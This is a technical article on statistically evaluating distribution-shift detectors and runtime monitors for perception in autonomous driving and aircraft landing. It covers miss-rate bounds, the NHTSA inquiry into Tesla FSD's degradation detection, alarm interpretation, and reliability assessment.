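real miss rate − λ · (simulated rate in the n matched drives − simulated rate in the N further drives)

With λ = 1, this is the same estimate as before. The best λ here is about 0.76, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 2.7 points. When N is very large, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the example, ρ is 0.74, so the simulator removes about 55% of the variance. If ρ were zero, the simulator would not reduce the variance, and using λ = 1 would raise the standard error to 5.6 points.

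The method also gives a wrong estimate if the further simulated drives don't match the real ones. If the large simulation contains more dense fog and the detector misses 30% of it, the estimate rises to 32% although nothing on the road has changed. Foggy drives also can't correct a simulation of snow, because the simulator may be accurate for one and poor for the other.

The gain disappears for the detectors that most need a tight bound. Suppose a detector has no misses in 59 real drives or their simulated copies, but misses 0.1% of the drives in a very large simulation. Every difference between a real drive and its copy is zero, so the formula gives an estimate of 0.1% with almost no uncertainty. But the detector could have misses on real roads that the simulator never reproduces, and observing none in 59 drives only bounds their rate at 5%. The valid upper bound on the miss rate is therefore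 about 5.1%, slightly worse than without the simulator. Simulation is more useful for finding types of shift that the detector misses, which the team can then test on real roads.

### Can a test set ever be large enough?

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that no test set of hand-collected images, however large, can establish an error rate for a safety-critical vision system. They apply this general argument about image recognition to shift detectors too, since researchers also evaluate those on test sets. They add that a car on a highway can't pause its perception while the images look unfamiliar.

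The argument rests on a formula for the mean squared error of an accuracy measured on n images from a population of N:

MSE = E[ρ²] · (N − 1)/n · (1 − n/N) · σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the model's results across the population, which is at most 1/4, and ρ is now the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. In a random sample, E[ρ²] equals 1/(N − 1), so the error shrinks as n grows. If people choose the images, they may favour easy ones, which would make ρ positive, and we can't determine ρ from the test data alone.

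If the test set contains half of all possible images and ρ is 0.1, the MSE is 0.0025. This is a typical error of 5 percentage points, no better than that of a random sample of 100 images. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that measuring accuracy to within 5 points requires at least half the population. For a population of 10²⁰ images, half is 5 × 10¹⁹ images.

That conclusion is too strong. They also quote a limit showing that E[ρ²] can't exceed n/(N − n), so a correlation of 0.1 is possible only if the test set contains about 1% of all possible images. No real test set contains anywhere near that share. For realistic sizes, the formula allows an error anywhere between zero and 50 points. It therefore proves that a large number of images doesn't guarantee an accurate measurement, but not that the measured accuracy is far off.

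There is evidence that the way test data are selected affects the results. Image classifiers do worse on new test sets, even when researchers collect them by the original procedure, and one non-random survey of 250,000 people was only as accurate as a random sample of ten. Selection can bias tests of shift detectors in the same way. If a team collects foggy drives only on mornings that seem safe enough to go out, the detector might miss 2% of the collected drives but 8% of all foggy drives. Collecting ten thousand drives this way would measure the 2% very precisely but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 8%.

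Goldman and Tsotsos call a dataset with a set number of images per category a quota sample. A shift test with ten episodes of each type is also a quota sample. Weighting the results by type, which statisticians call post-stratification, corrects the mix of fog and snow but can't correct for choosing fog episodes that are easy to detect.

They do accept random samples where some process supplies the images. A hospital can test a model on every X-ray it takes in a year, provided that next year's are similar. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to driving in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*. They propose that the population be everything a fleet with one sensor configuration records over a long period, such as a year. The team then tests a stated hypothesis about that population.

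For a shift detector, one such hypothesis is that everything it accepts as normal lies inside the operational design domain. Accepting a drive outside the domain is then a miss, and testing for such misses requires data from outside it. To collect such data, Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest first selling the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners use in all reasonable situations, and restricting the domain only when the car later gains automated driving. They also advise defining the domain by visible features such as weather. A detector can't be expected to enforce a domain limited to Munich, because Munich's streets look much like those of other German cities.

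Once a team states the population, the number of possible images no longer matters. If the team draws 59 out-of-domain drives at random from the fleet's log for one year and the detector flags them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is 5%, whether the log holds a thousand such drives or a million. The result applies to the conditions the fleet met that year. Extending it to the next year or another country requires further assumptions, as Goldman and Tsotsos would insist, but a team can state and check them.

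### Tesla's degradation detection system

An investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) shows how hard it is to measure a miss rate in real driving. It concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. This system is close to a shift detector for visibility, with handover to the driver as the fallback.

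NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla FSD in low visibility on 17 October 2024 over four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, which is also a miss. The investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA is still investigating whether there is a defect.

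Tesla began work on an update to the system in June 2024. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla also said that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation from glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA didn't yet know when Tesla had deployed the method or in which cars. Elon Musk, quoted by Jalopnik, said Tesla dropped radar because vision had become so good that radar only added noise.

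Three in nine is weak evidence of the new version's miss rate, because all nine incidents come from the cases where the old version did badly. Testing on them can't uncover shifts that the old version caught and the new one misses.

The nine incidents also give no miss rate for the old version, because they include only misses that ended in a crash and came to NHTSA's attention. They leave out misses on an empty road or with an alert driver, and every occasion when the system warned in time. Nine misses would be a rate of 0.9% if the cars met degraded visibility 1,000 times, and 0.0009% if they met it a million times. Both figures are minimums, because even the count of crashes may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

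In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for several figures that could serve as denominators. One is monthly mileage in each driving mode, which NHTSA could use to calculate crashes per mile with FSD engaged. To calculate a miss rate, it would also need to know how often those miles included fog, glare or dust.

In the letter's most direct request, NHTSA asks for the thresholds of two versions of the degradation detection system, their counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data. Dividing the false negatives by all the degraded cases gives a miss rate for Tesla's dataset. That rate would apply to the road only if the dataset had the same mix of conditions as the road. NHTSA doesn't explicitly ask for separate counts for each condition, but it does ask how long the system takes to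 recognise each one and alert the driver, which would show whether a detection came in time.

Tesla was also asked what it changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes altered the false-negative rate. No request directly covers how often FSD encountered degraded visibility across the whole fleet and how often it then warned the driver. Calculating a miss rate for actual driving would require both figures. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The letter lets Tesla request confidential treatment for business information, so the counts may not become public even if Tesla supplies them.

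## What an alarm or its absence says about the perception output

The false-alarm rate and the miss rate describe how a detector behaves when the evaluator already knows whether conditions have shifted. On the road, the vehicle has to act on an alarm or its absence without that knowledge. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a shift, given the detector's output, from the two error rates and the base rate, which is the share of episodes that contain a shift.

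### Alarms, silence and the base rate

Let π be the base rate, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. A share π(1 − m) of all episodes has both a shift and an alarm, and a share (1 − π)f has an alarm but no shift. The probability that an alarm is correct is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is the precision from the opening section. The same reasoning applies to episodes without an alarm.

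P(shift | alarm) = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

P(shift | silence) = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

In a hypothetical example, 1% of episodes contain a shift, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 are shifted, and the detector raises an alarm in 90 of them. It also raises an alarm in 495 of the 9,900 normal episodes. Of the 585 alarms, 90 (about 15%) are correct. The detector raises no alarm in the other 9,415 episodes, 10 of which are shifted, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a shift from 1% to about 0.1%.

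The table shows the same detector at other base rates.

| Base rate | Chance of a shift after an alarm | Chance of a shift after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

On a test set with equal numbers of shifted and normal episodes (the last row), alarms look far more trustworthy than they would on ordinary roads. The base rate also varies by place and season, so a car entering a river valley on a November morning could reasonably use a higher base rate than the yearly average, for example one based on a fog forecast.

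The example treats the error rates as exact, which they never are in practice. Suppose they come from a test with 2 misses in 20 shifted episodes and 2 false alarms in 40 normal ones. The 95% upper bounds are then 28% for misses and 15% for false alarms. At these bounds, an alarm is right only 4.6% of the time, and silence lowers the chance of a shift to 0.33%, a factor of three instead of the more than nine given by the point estimates.

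Upper bounds on the miss and false-alarm rates are the cautious choice for interpreting silence, because both errors make it less reassuring. They can be the wrong choice for interpreting alarms. With the upper bounds, 4.6% of alarms are right, and a team might argue from this that drivers can ignore most alarms. But with the lower bounds from the same test (1.8% for misses and 0.9% for false alarms), the figure is about 52%, and sixty episodes are too few to tell which figure is more accurate.

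These probabilities apply to a whole episode. Within an episode, the absence of an alarm carries little information until the detector has had time to respond, so one second without an alarm after entering a fog bank does not justify continuing at full speed. A second alarm on the next frame does not multiply the odds again, because neighbouring frames mostly repeat the same evidence.

Silence is much less informative about whether the perception output is wrong. The hypothetical module from the discussion of error labels is wrong in 40% of shifted cases and 5% of normal ones. If, within each group, it fails equally often with and without an alarm, the chance of a wrong output in the 1% example is 5.4% before the detector's result is known, 10% after an alarm and 5.0% after silence.

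### When to switch to the fallback

The probability of a shift doesn't settle what the vehicle should do. That also depends on three costs: the average harm H if the vehicle carries on through a shift, the harm R that remains if it uses the fallback during a shift, and the cost N of a fallback that wasn't needed. If p is the current probability of a shift, carrying on costs pH on average, and the fallback costs pR + (1 − p)N. The fallback is cheaper when

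p > N / (N + H − R)

If R is as large as H, the fallback doesn't help and the vehicle should never use it.

In the same invented example, suppose a needless slowdown on a city street has a penalty of 1, carrying on through a shift 100, and slowing down in a shift 20. The vehicle should slow down when p, the probability of a shift, exceeds 1/81, or about 1.2%. It should therefore still slow down for an alarm that is wrong 85% of the time, because p is then 15%.

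Hard braking is harder to justify on a busy motorway, because a car behind may not stop in time. If needless braking does a harm of 30 and braking in a shift leaves a harm of 50, p has to exceed 37.5%, so the same alarm, with p at 15%, doesn't justify it. Easing off gently may still be worthwhile. If that does a harm of 1 when needless and leaves a harm of 60 in a shift, the expected harm after the alarm is 15 for carrying on, 33 for braking hard and 10 for easing off. With these numbers, braking hard is better than easing off only when p exceeds 74%.

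The same costs determine the best threshold for the detector. It should alarm when a score is more typical of shifted than of normal data by at least the ratio

(1 − π)N / [π(H − R)]

The table applies this to scores that follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for normal episodes and 3 for shifted ones.

| Situation and fallback | Base rate | N | H − R | Best threshold | False alarms | Misses |
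|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street, slow down | 1% | 1 | 80 | 1.57 | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Same street with fog forecast | 10% | 1 | 80 | 0.77 | 22% | 1.3% |
| Empty road at twice the speed, slow down | 1% | 1 | 320 | 1.11 | 13% | 2.9% |
| Busy motorway, brake hard | 1% | 30 | 50 | 2.86 | 0.2% | 44% |
| Busy motorway, ease off | 1% | 1 | 40 | 1.80 | 3.6% | 12% |

The third row assumes that harm grows with collision energy, which quadruples when speed doubles. Higher speed therefore favours a lower threshold as long as the fallback stays safe, but it also makes abrupt braking in traffic more dangerous, which favours a higher one. When the fallback is hard braking in traffic, the best threshold for this detector still gives a high miss rate of 44%.

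If a vehicle changes its threshold with speed and traffic, the team has to estimate the error rates at each setting. The team can score the same recorded episodes at every setting it fixed in advance.

### What false alarms do to drivers

When the fallback is a request for the driver to take over, it helps only if the driver responds. Suppose a driver has learned from false alarms to ignore half of all alarms. The detector in the example still misses 10% of shifts, but the driver also ignores half of the alarms for the other 90%, so 55% of shifts get no response.

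The available measurements cover people's trust more than their responses. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) tracked how participants' trust changed in the 10 seconds after a false alarm. Trust fell after 25.2% of the false alarms and rose after 18.5%. Late false alarms were more likely than early ones to lower trust, and also more likely to raise it. The percentages imply about 150 false alarms, with 38 falls and 28 rises. If these changes were independent, and falls and rises were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the net loss of trust is uncertain. Scenarios in which the alarm didn't activate reduced trust more than those in which it did.

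Two driving-simulator experiments on takeover requests, *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) and *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023), rely on earlier findings that false alarms and misses each reduce trust, and use these errors to create groups with different levels of trust. One group received eight valid requests. Another received four valid and four false ones, and in a third the car failed to issue four of the eight requests. The 50% share of false requests is well below the 85% in the example with a 1% base rate, while the 50% miss rate is far above that detector's 10%. Results from such experiments may therefore understate the effect of false alarms on a real driver and overstate the effect of misses.

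None of this measures how much later a driver brakes after repeated false alarms, which a designer would need to know. The cost rule can still account for the effect in principle if N includes the slower or weaker response to later alarms as well as the interruption itself. This raises the threshold for a takeover request above the one for automatic slowing, but only to a limited extent, because a higher threshold causes more misses, which also reduce trust.

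### Trading coverage against risk

Instead of setting penalties for false alarms and misses, an evaluator can plot a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of outputs for which the detector raises no alarm, and risk is the probability that one of these outputs is wrong. The curve shows how risk changes as a stricter threshold lowers coverage.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier result for road images in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They used three networks that label every pixel of a street image as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on Cityscapes, a set of images mostly from German cities. For each pixel, they computed the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and its typical outputs for the predicted class. This distance accounts for how those outputs vary together. They rejected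 pixels beyond a threshold distance. They measured risk as 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true regions, which is stricter than a plain error rate.

The assumed requirement was at most 15% risk with at least 50% of the pixels covered. The table lists each network's coverage at 15% risk.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation set | 99% | 98% | 99% |
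| KITTI-360 validation set (Karlsruhe) | 86% | 46% | 93% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.3% | 0.01% | 43% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On the American images, the best network had a risk of about 43% without any rejection. Keeping half of the pixels would mean accepting a risk of 28.59%. Rejection lowered the risk, but it couldn't make a network that performed badly on these images meet the requirement. Henriksson and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in camera position and labelling rules, so differences between the roads may not explain all of the drop in performance.

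The curves are optimistic because the researchers scaled the thresholds separately to the range of distances in each image, which they say is infeasible while driving. Even so, a stricter threshold sometimes raised PSPNet's risk, because it removed correct pixels faster than wrong ones. Rejecting a pixel also doesn't make the scene safer by itself, because the car still has to drive somewhere. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that it should proceed with caution.

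### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

The trade has remained difficult in more recent work. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues combined three kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The monitors work in series, and an image has to pass all three:

1. The operational design domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach cone, using data from other sensors.
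2. The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects it if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
3. The model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal features. It rejects a detection if those features lie outside boxes drawn around the features of correct detections.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. Without a monitor, the network missed the runway or misplaced its box in about 20% of the images, a hazard of 0.202. All three monitors together rejected about half of these errors, which gave a safety gain of 0.097 and left a residual hazard of 0.105. They also rejected many correct outputs, for an availability cost of 0.311.

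The published totals also give coverage and risk.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 23% | 20% | 80% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 81% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 20% | 8% | 89% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 59% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, since their combined safety gain is fairly close to the sum of their separate gains. The last column is less encouraging. Together, the three monitors reject 41% of the images and catch 48% of the errors, but rejecting 41% at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The output is wrong for 17.7% of the images that pass all three, barely less than when the model-scope monitor is used alone. Most of the useful information about errors comes from that monitor, while the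 other two mainly reduce coverage, though they may still be needed to enforce the stated operating conditions.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the same images with fog, blur, noise or extra brightness, each at three strengths. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the operational design domain monitor couldn't detect the changes, and they tested only the other two monitors.

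| Images | Network wrong | OOD monitor rejects (errors / correct) | Model-scope monitor rejects (errors / correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 20% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor removed the whole hazard under defocus blur and heavy noise, but only by rejecting every image. Its availability cost was highest under light noise, at 0.679. The cost fell to 0.184 under heavy noise only because the network got just 18% of those images right, which left fewer correct outputs for the monitor to reject. Dario and colleagues find a high rejection rate acceptable here because such corruption is rare in practice. That reasoning fails for an aircraft on a foggy day, when nearly every image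 is affected.

Under heavy noise, an output was more likely to be right if the model-scope monitor rejected it. The monitor checks the features of detected runways, so a likely reason is that the network often detected no runway, which left the monitor with nothing to check. Dario and colleagues consider the availability of all these monitors too low for safety-critical use.

### Designing a controller from confusion tables

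A controller can weigh an alarm together with the perception output, rather than respond to every alarm in a fixed way, if its designers know how often each combination is wrong. They can get this from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true state receives each prediction. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) uses such a table to compute the probability that a whole system meets its specification when the controller treats the perception output as true.

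In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) design the controller itself this way. In their main example, a robot stops at a waypoint, and a network predicts whether the robot would collide with another moving agent if it went on. A runtime check passes if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80%. The researchers build one confusion matrix for predictions that pass the check and another for those that fail.

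The counts come from 49,000 test samples. In the robot's model, a nearby agent is on a collision course 25% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Prediction | Confidence check | Chance of a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | passed | 82% |
| Collision | failed | 46% |
| Clear | failed | 9.6% |
| Clear | passed | 1.8% |

These error rates then go into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Software calculates the chance of a collision and the journey time for each possible controller, discards those with less than a 90% chance of a collision-free journey, and keeps the best trade-offs among the rest. A hand calculation from the published figures gives results for three controllers. If the robot waits whenever the network predicts a collision, it collides in 2.8% of journeys and waits 0.5 times per journey on average. If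 it also waits when a "clear" prediction fails the check, collisions fall to 1.2% and waits rise to 0.8. If it waits only for collision predictions that pass the check, it collides in 13% of journeys, which fails the 90% requirement.

Calinescu and colleagues also designed a system that alerts inattentive drivers. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses between visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. Both the risk and the nuisance from alerts must stay within limits over a 45-minute trip. When the researchers designed controllers as if the network were always right, none met both limits, but controllers designed from the confusion matrices did.

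They prove that if the probabilities in the tables are exact, adding another runtime check can never make the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore a useless check and do the opposite of what an always-wrong check indicates. With real data, each extra check doubles the number of tables and leaves fewer examples in each, so a new check can make the estimates worse even though it adds information.

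### How estimation errors reach the controller

Suppose the robot's developers had only 31 collision-course examples, and the network wrongly called 3 of them clear. Under the rule that the robot waits whenever the network predicts a collision, the estimated collision rate is again 2.8%. Using the 95% upper bound on the network's miss rate, 23%, raises the estimated collision rate to 6.5%. The robot would appear to meet a requirement of 95% collision-free journeys under the point estimate, but not under the bound.

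An error with an empty cell in the confusion matrix may still occur in operation. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analysed an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Their confusion matrix for the aircraft's heading covers three states and 11,108 images. The network assigned none of the 2,101 images in one state to one of the two wrong states, so a model built on point estimates gives that error zero probability. The 95% upper bound on its probability is 0.14% per image. At that rate, the error would have about an even chance of occurring at least once in 500 independent readings.

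Păsăreanu and colleagues warn that such estimates "can be off by an arbitrary amount" and use the counts to calculate a confidence interval for the system's overall probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that an interval for each cell still isn't enough if conditions vary within the cell. A network might detect 95% of cars at 10 metres and 75% at 20. A model that combines these distances and uses 85% is too optimistic for a car that has to start braking at 20 metres.

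Cleaveland and colleagues therefore estimate how detection changes with distance, give each transition in the model a range of probabilities, and use software to search for the worst case within those ranges. They prove that the resulting safety estimate is conservative with high probability. It was also conservative in tests of an emergency braking system, including one with an object detector in CARLA, whereas the estimates from simpler methods were not. However, wide ranges can make a safe system fail the analysis.

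Shift remains the largest gap, because Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images stays fixed, and Calinescu and colleagues assume that the test data represent the conditions of use. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate error model for each environmental condition, so fog and clear weather have separate tables. A controller that switches between such tables while driving would rely on a shift detector to identify the current condition, and that detector has its own false alarms and misses. If the detector misses a shift, the controller keeps using the wrong table. With the landing monitors, a controller using a table measured on clear images would treat a model-scope rejection as a warning, although under heavy noise the rejected outputs were the most likely to be right.

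## Deciding whether a perception module may be relied on

Before a vehicle enters service, its makers must decide whether, and in which conditions, it may act on the perception module's output. The detector's miss rate matters because some of the module's dangerous errors will come without an alarm. The hourly rate of these errors also depends on how often the vehicle meets unfamiliar conditions and how often the module fails in them.

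### The rate of undetected dangerous errors

For one type of shift, such as dense fog, the rate is

undetected dangerous errors per hour = λ · q · m

Here λ is the number of times per hour the vehicle encounters the shift, and q is the probability that the module then makes a dangerous error. The last factor, m, is the probability that the detector raises no alarm in time, given that the module makes such an error. The rates for different types of shift add up, but types that nobody foresaw have no measured rate.

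In an invented example, a car meets dense fog once every 1,000 hours, the module errs dangerously in 20% of these encounters, and a test puts an upper bound of 5% on the detector's miss rate, m. The rate of undetected dangerous errors is then at most 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.00001 per hour, or 1 in 100,000 hours. A thousand cars that each drive 300 hours a year could together average three such errors a year.

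If the makers permit only 1 in 10 million hours, m must be at most 0.05%. By the formula for tests without errors, the team needs about 5,990 episodes without a miss to show this with 95% confidence, compared with 59 for the 5% bound. But m applies only to episodes in which the module errs dangerously. If that happens in one foggy episode in five, the team has to record about 30,000 foggy episodes to get 5,990 that count. The team can use any 5,990 foggy episodes instead only if the detector misses no more often when the module errs than when it doesn't.

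An undetected error does not always cause an accident, since the other driver may brake or the overlooked object may be out of the car's path. The error rate can still strongly affect the number of accidents. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modeled intersections and found visibly fewer accidents with a perception-failure probability of 1 in 10,000 than with 1 in 1,000. The model assumes that the car drives perfectly once it has detected a hazard.

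### When the detector and the module fail together

A shift detector often reads the same camera frames as the perception module, and may use the module's own features. Whatever causes the module to miss a pedestrian can therefore also keep the shift score low. But the thickest fog causes the most perception errors and probably also the highest shift scores.

Suppose a team records 1,000 foggy episodes. The module makes a dangerous error in 200 of them, and the detector misses 50. The miss rate is 5% in every row of the table, but the rows differ in how many of the missed episodes also contain a dangerous error.

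| Misses among the 200 dangerous errors | m | Undetected dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1 in 500,000 hours |
| 10 (no relationship) | 5% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 40 | 20% | 1 in 25,000 hours |
| 50 (all misses) | 25% | 1 in 20,000 hours |

A team that knows only the overall miss rate has to assume the worst case, which is the last row. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 10 million hours under that assumption, the team needs an overall miss rate of at most 0.01%. Showing this again takes about 30,000 foggy episodes without a miss.

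Software engineers faced this problem before neural networks were used to drive cars. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) studies programs in which a "primary" component produces an output and a checker inspects it. The paper defines the checker's coverage as the probability that it flags a failure of the primary, given that the failure occurs. In the notation above, coverage is 1 − m.

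Let θ be the primary's failure probability in a given condition and C the checker's coverage in that condition. Then

P(undetected failure) = E[θ] · (1 − E[C]) − cov(θ, C)

where E is the average over conditions as they occur in use. The first term is what a team gets by averaging the two rates separately and multiplying them. The covariance corrects for conditions in which the primary fails often and the checker is unusually good or bad.

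For example, light and dense fog might be equally common. The module errs in 10% of light-fog episodes and 30% of dense-fog ones, while the detector catches 99% of the errors in light fog and 91% in dense fog. Multiplying the averages (20% errors, 5% of them missed) gives an undetected error in 1% of episodes, but the true figure is 1.4%. If the detector's two coverage figures are swapped, the true figure is 0.6%. Popov and Strigini point out that the sign of the covariance is normally unknown, so the product of the averages isn't a bound. To get the right coverage, the team has to weight each condition by its share of the module's errors, not by how often it occurs.

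Engineers also can't carry coverage over to another module or mix of conditions. Popov and Strigini show that such a change can, in principle, move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. They describe one case where carrying it over is reasonable, in which engineers expose a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in use. This causes more faults but leaves the mix of faults the same. Seeking out foggy mornings is similar, provided the fog is like what the fleet will meet. Adding artificial noise to images is more like injecting artificial bugs into software, which the checker may catch much more or less often than real ones.

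The fallback makes coverage hard to measure on the road. If the car brakes on an alarm and doesn't crash, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that evaluators then have to reconstruct from the log what the car would have done without the alarm. The reconstruction depends on a simulation, which may be wrong about how other drivers would have reacted.

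### Bounds on several factors at once

So far, we have treated λ and q as known exactly, but a team has to estimate them too. Suppose 10,000 hours of fleet logs contain 10 encounters with dense fog. In a separate test of 295 foggy episodes, the module makes dangerous errors in 59, and the detector catches all 59.

As with the joint bounds on misses and false alarms, the team has to split the permitted 5% risk equally among the three factors, so each gets a bound at 98.3% confidence. This works even if the estimates are related.

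| Factor | Result | 95% bound | 98.3% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per hour (λ) | 10 in 10,000 hours | 0.0017 | 0.0019 |
| Dangerous error (q) | 59 of 295 | 24% | 25% |
| Miss, given such an error (m) | 0 of 59 | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Undetected dangerous errors | | 1 in 49,000 hours | 1 in 31,000 hours |

Only the last column supports an overall confidence of 95%. The team can do better by counting undetected errors directly. There were none in 295 foggy episodes, so a single bound of 1.2% at 97.5% confidence can replace q and m. Combining this with a 97.5% bound on λ gives 1 in 44,000 hours. The direct count also avoids the assumption that the detector and the module fail independently.

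### Combining prior argument with a few tests

Teams usually know something about a system before the final test, for example from design reviews or earlier products. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution. When a test produces few errors or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of that prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor makes only two statements: a confidence θ (no longer the failure probability above) that the error rate is at most an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which the rate can't be. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support. After n tests without an error, the guaranteed confidence that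 the rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst-case prior puts all the good cases exactly at ε and all the bad ones just above p, where they are hardest to tell apart.

Zhao and colleagues apply this formula to crashes and deaths per mile, but it also works for m. The table uses the requirement of 0.05% and an engineering goal ten times stricter, 0.005%.

| Prior confidence that m is at most 0.005% | Episodes without a miss for 95% confidence in 0.05% |
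|---|---|
| 50% | about 6,540 |
| 80% | about 3,460 |
| 90% | about 1,660 |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the method needs more episodes than the 5,990 required by the ordinary bound, but with 90% it needs barely a quarter as many. However, the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this particular detector, unlike the ordinary 95%.

The saving depends on what evidence supports the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using verification of simple safety subsystems and the record of similar systems developed in the same way. It's hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that a learned detector misses at most 1 in 20,000 dangerous errors, when most published tests contain a few hundred episodes or fewer.

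A single miss also removes the advantage. With a prior confidence of 90% and a floor of one in a million, the method needs about 13,950 episodes if one of them contains a miss, compared with about 9,490 for the ordinary bound.

Salako and Muhammad found a sharper effect in a vehicle monitor that can err by false alarm or by miss. Their assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor errs at most once in about 9 billion classifications, and wants 95% confidence in a looser bound. As long as no errors occur, distinguishing false alarms from misses makes no difference to the assessor.

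They then suppose that one error follows about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who treats all errors alike regains the lost confidence after roughly 10 billion more correct classifications. An assessor who separates the kinds of error, and assumes a tiny minimum rate for each, needs about 10 trillion more. If the assessor assumes a minimum only for the total error rate, confidence drops to zero and never recovers. That prior allows that every good monitor might make only one kind of error, so one error of the other kind rules out all the good monitors.

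The figures are illustrative, but they give a practical reason to log whether each error was a miss or a false alarm. If the log doesn't record this, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible split of the errors between the two types and using the lowest.

They also examined the effect of doubting that successive classifications are independent. If there is any such doubt, a longer run without errors raises the guaranteed confidence at first but eventually lowers it towards zero, because even a poor monitor can go a very long time without an error while conditions stay easy. Ten thousand error-free episodes on the same sunny road may therefore add little to the case for a detector.

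### Can testing reach the required rates?

The case against relying on tests alone rests mostly on the mileage they would require. Zhao and colleagues give a likely target of one death per 10 billion miles. To show this with 95% confidence, vehicles would have to drive about 30 billion miles without a death. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo draws on over 100 million autonomous miles, about a three-hundredth of the required distance. Earlier researchers on safety-critical software called such targets "ultra-high reliability", and Zhao and colleagues agree that some will remain too high to verify in practice.

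The opposing view is that redundancy can reduce the testing needed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one accident caused by the car per billion hours, and argues that sensing systems tested separately need on the order of 100,000 examples each instead of a billion. If two systems each pass 100,000 tests without a dangerous error, the upper bound on each one's rate of such errors is 3 in 100,000, and multiplying the two bounds gives about 1 in a billion.

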